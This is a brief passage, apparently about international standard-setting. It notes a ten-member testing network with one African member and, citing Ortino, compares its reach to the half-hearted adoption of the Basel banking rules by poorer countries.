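The testing network has ten members, one of them African. We can only guess from banking whether countries outside the network would follow standards that others wrote. Many poorer countries adopted the Basel rules but, in Ortino's account, did so half-heartedly.
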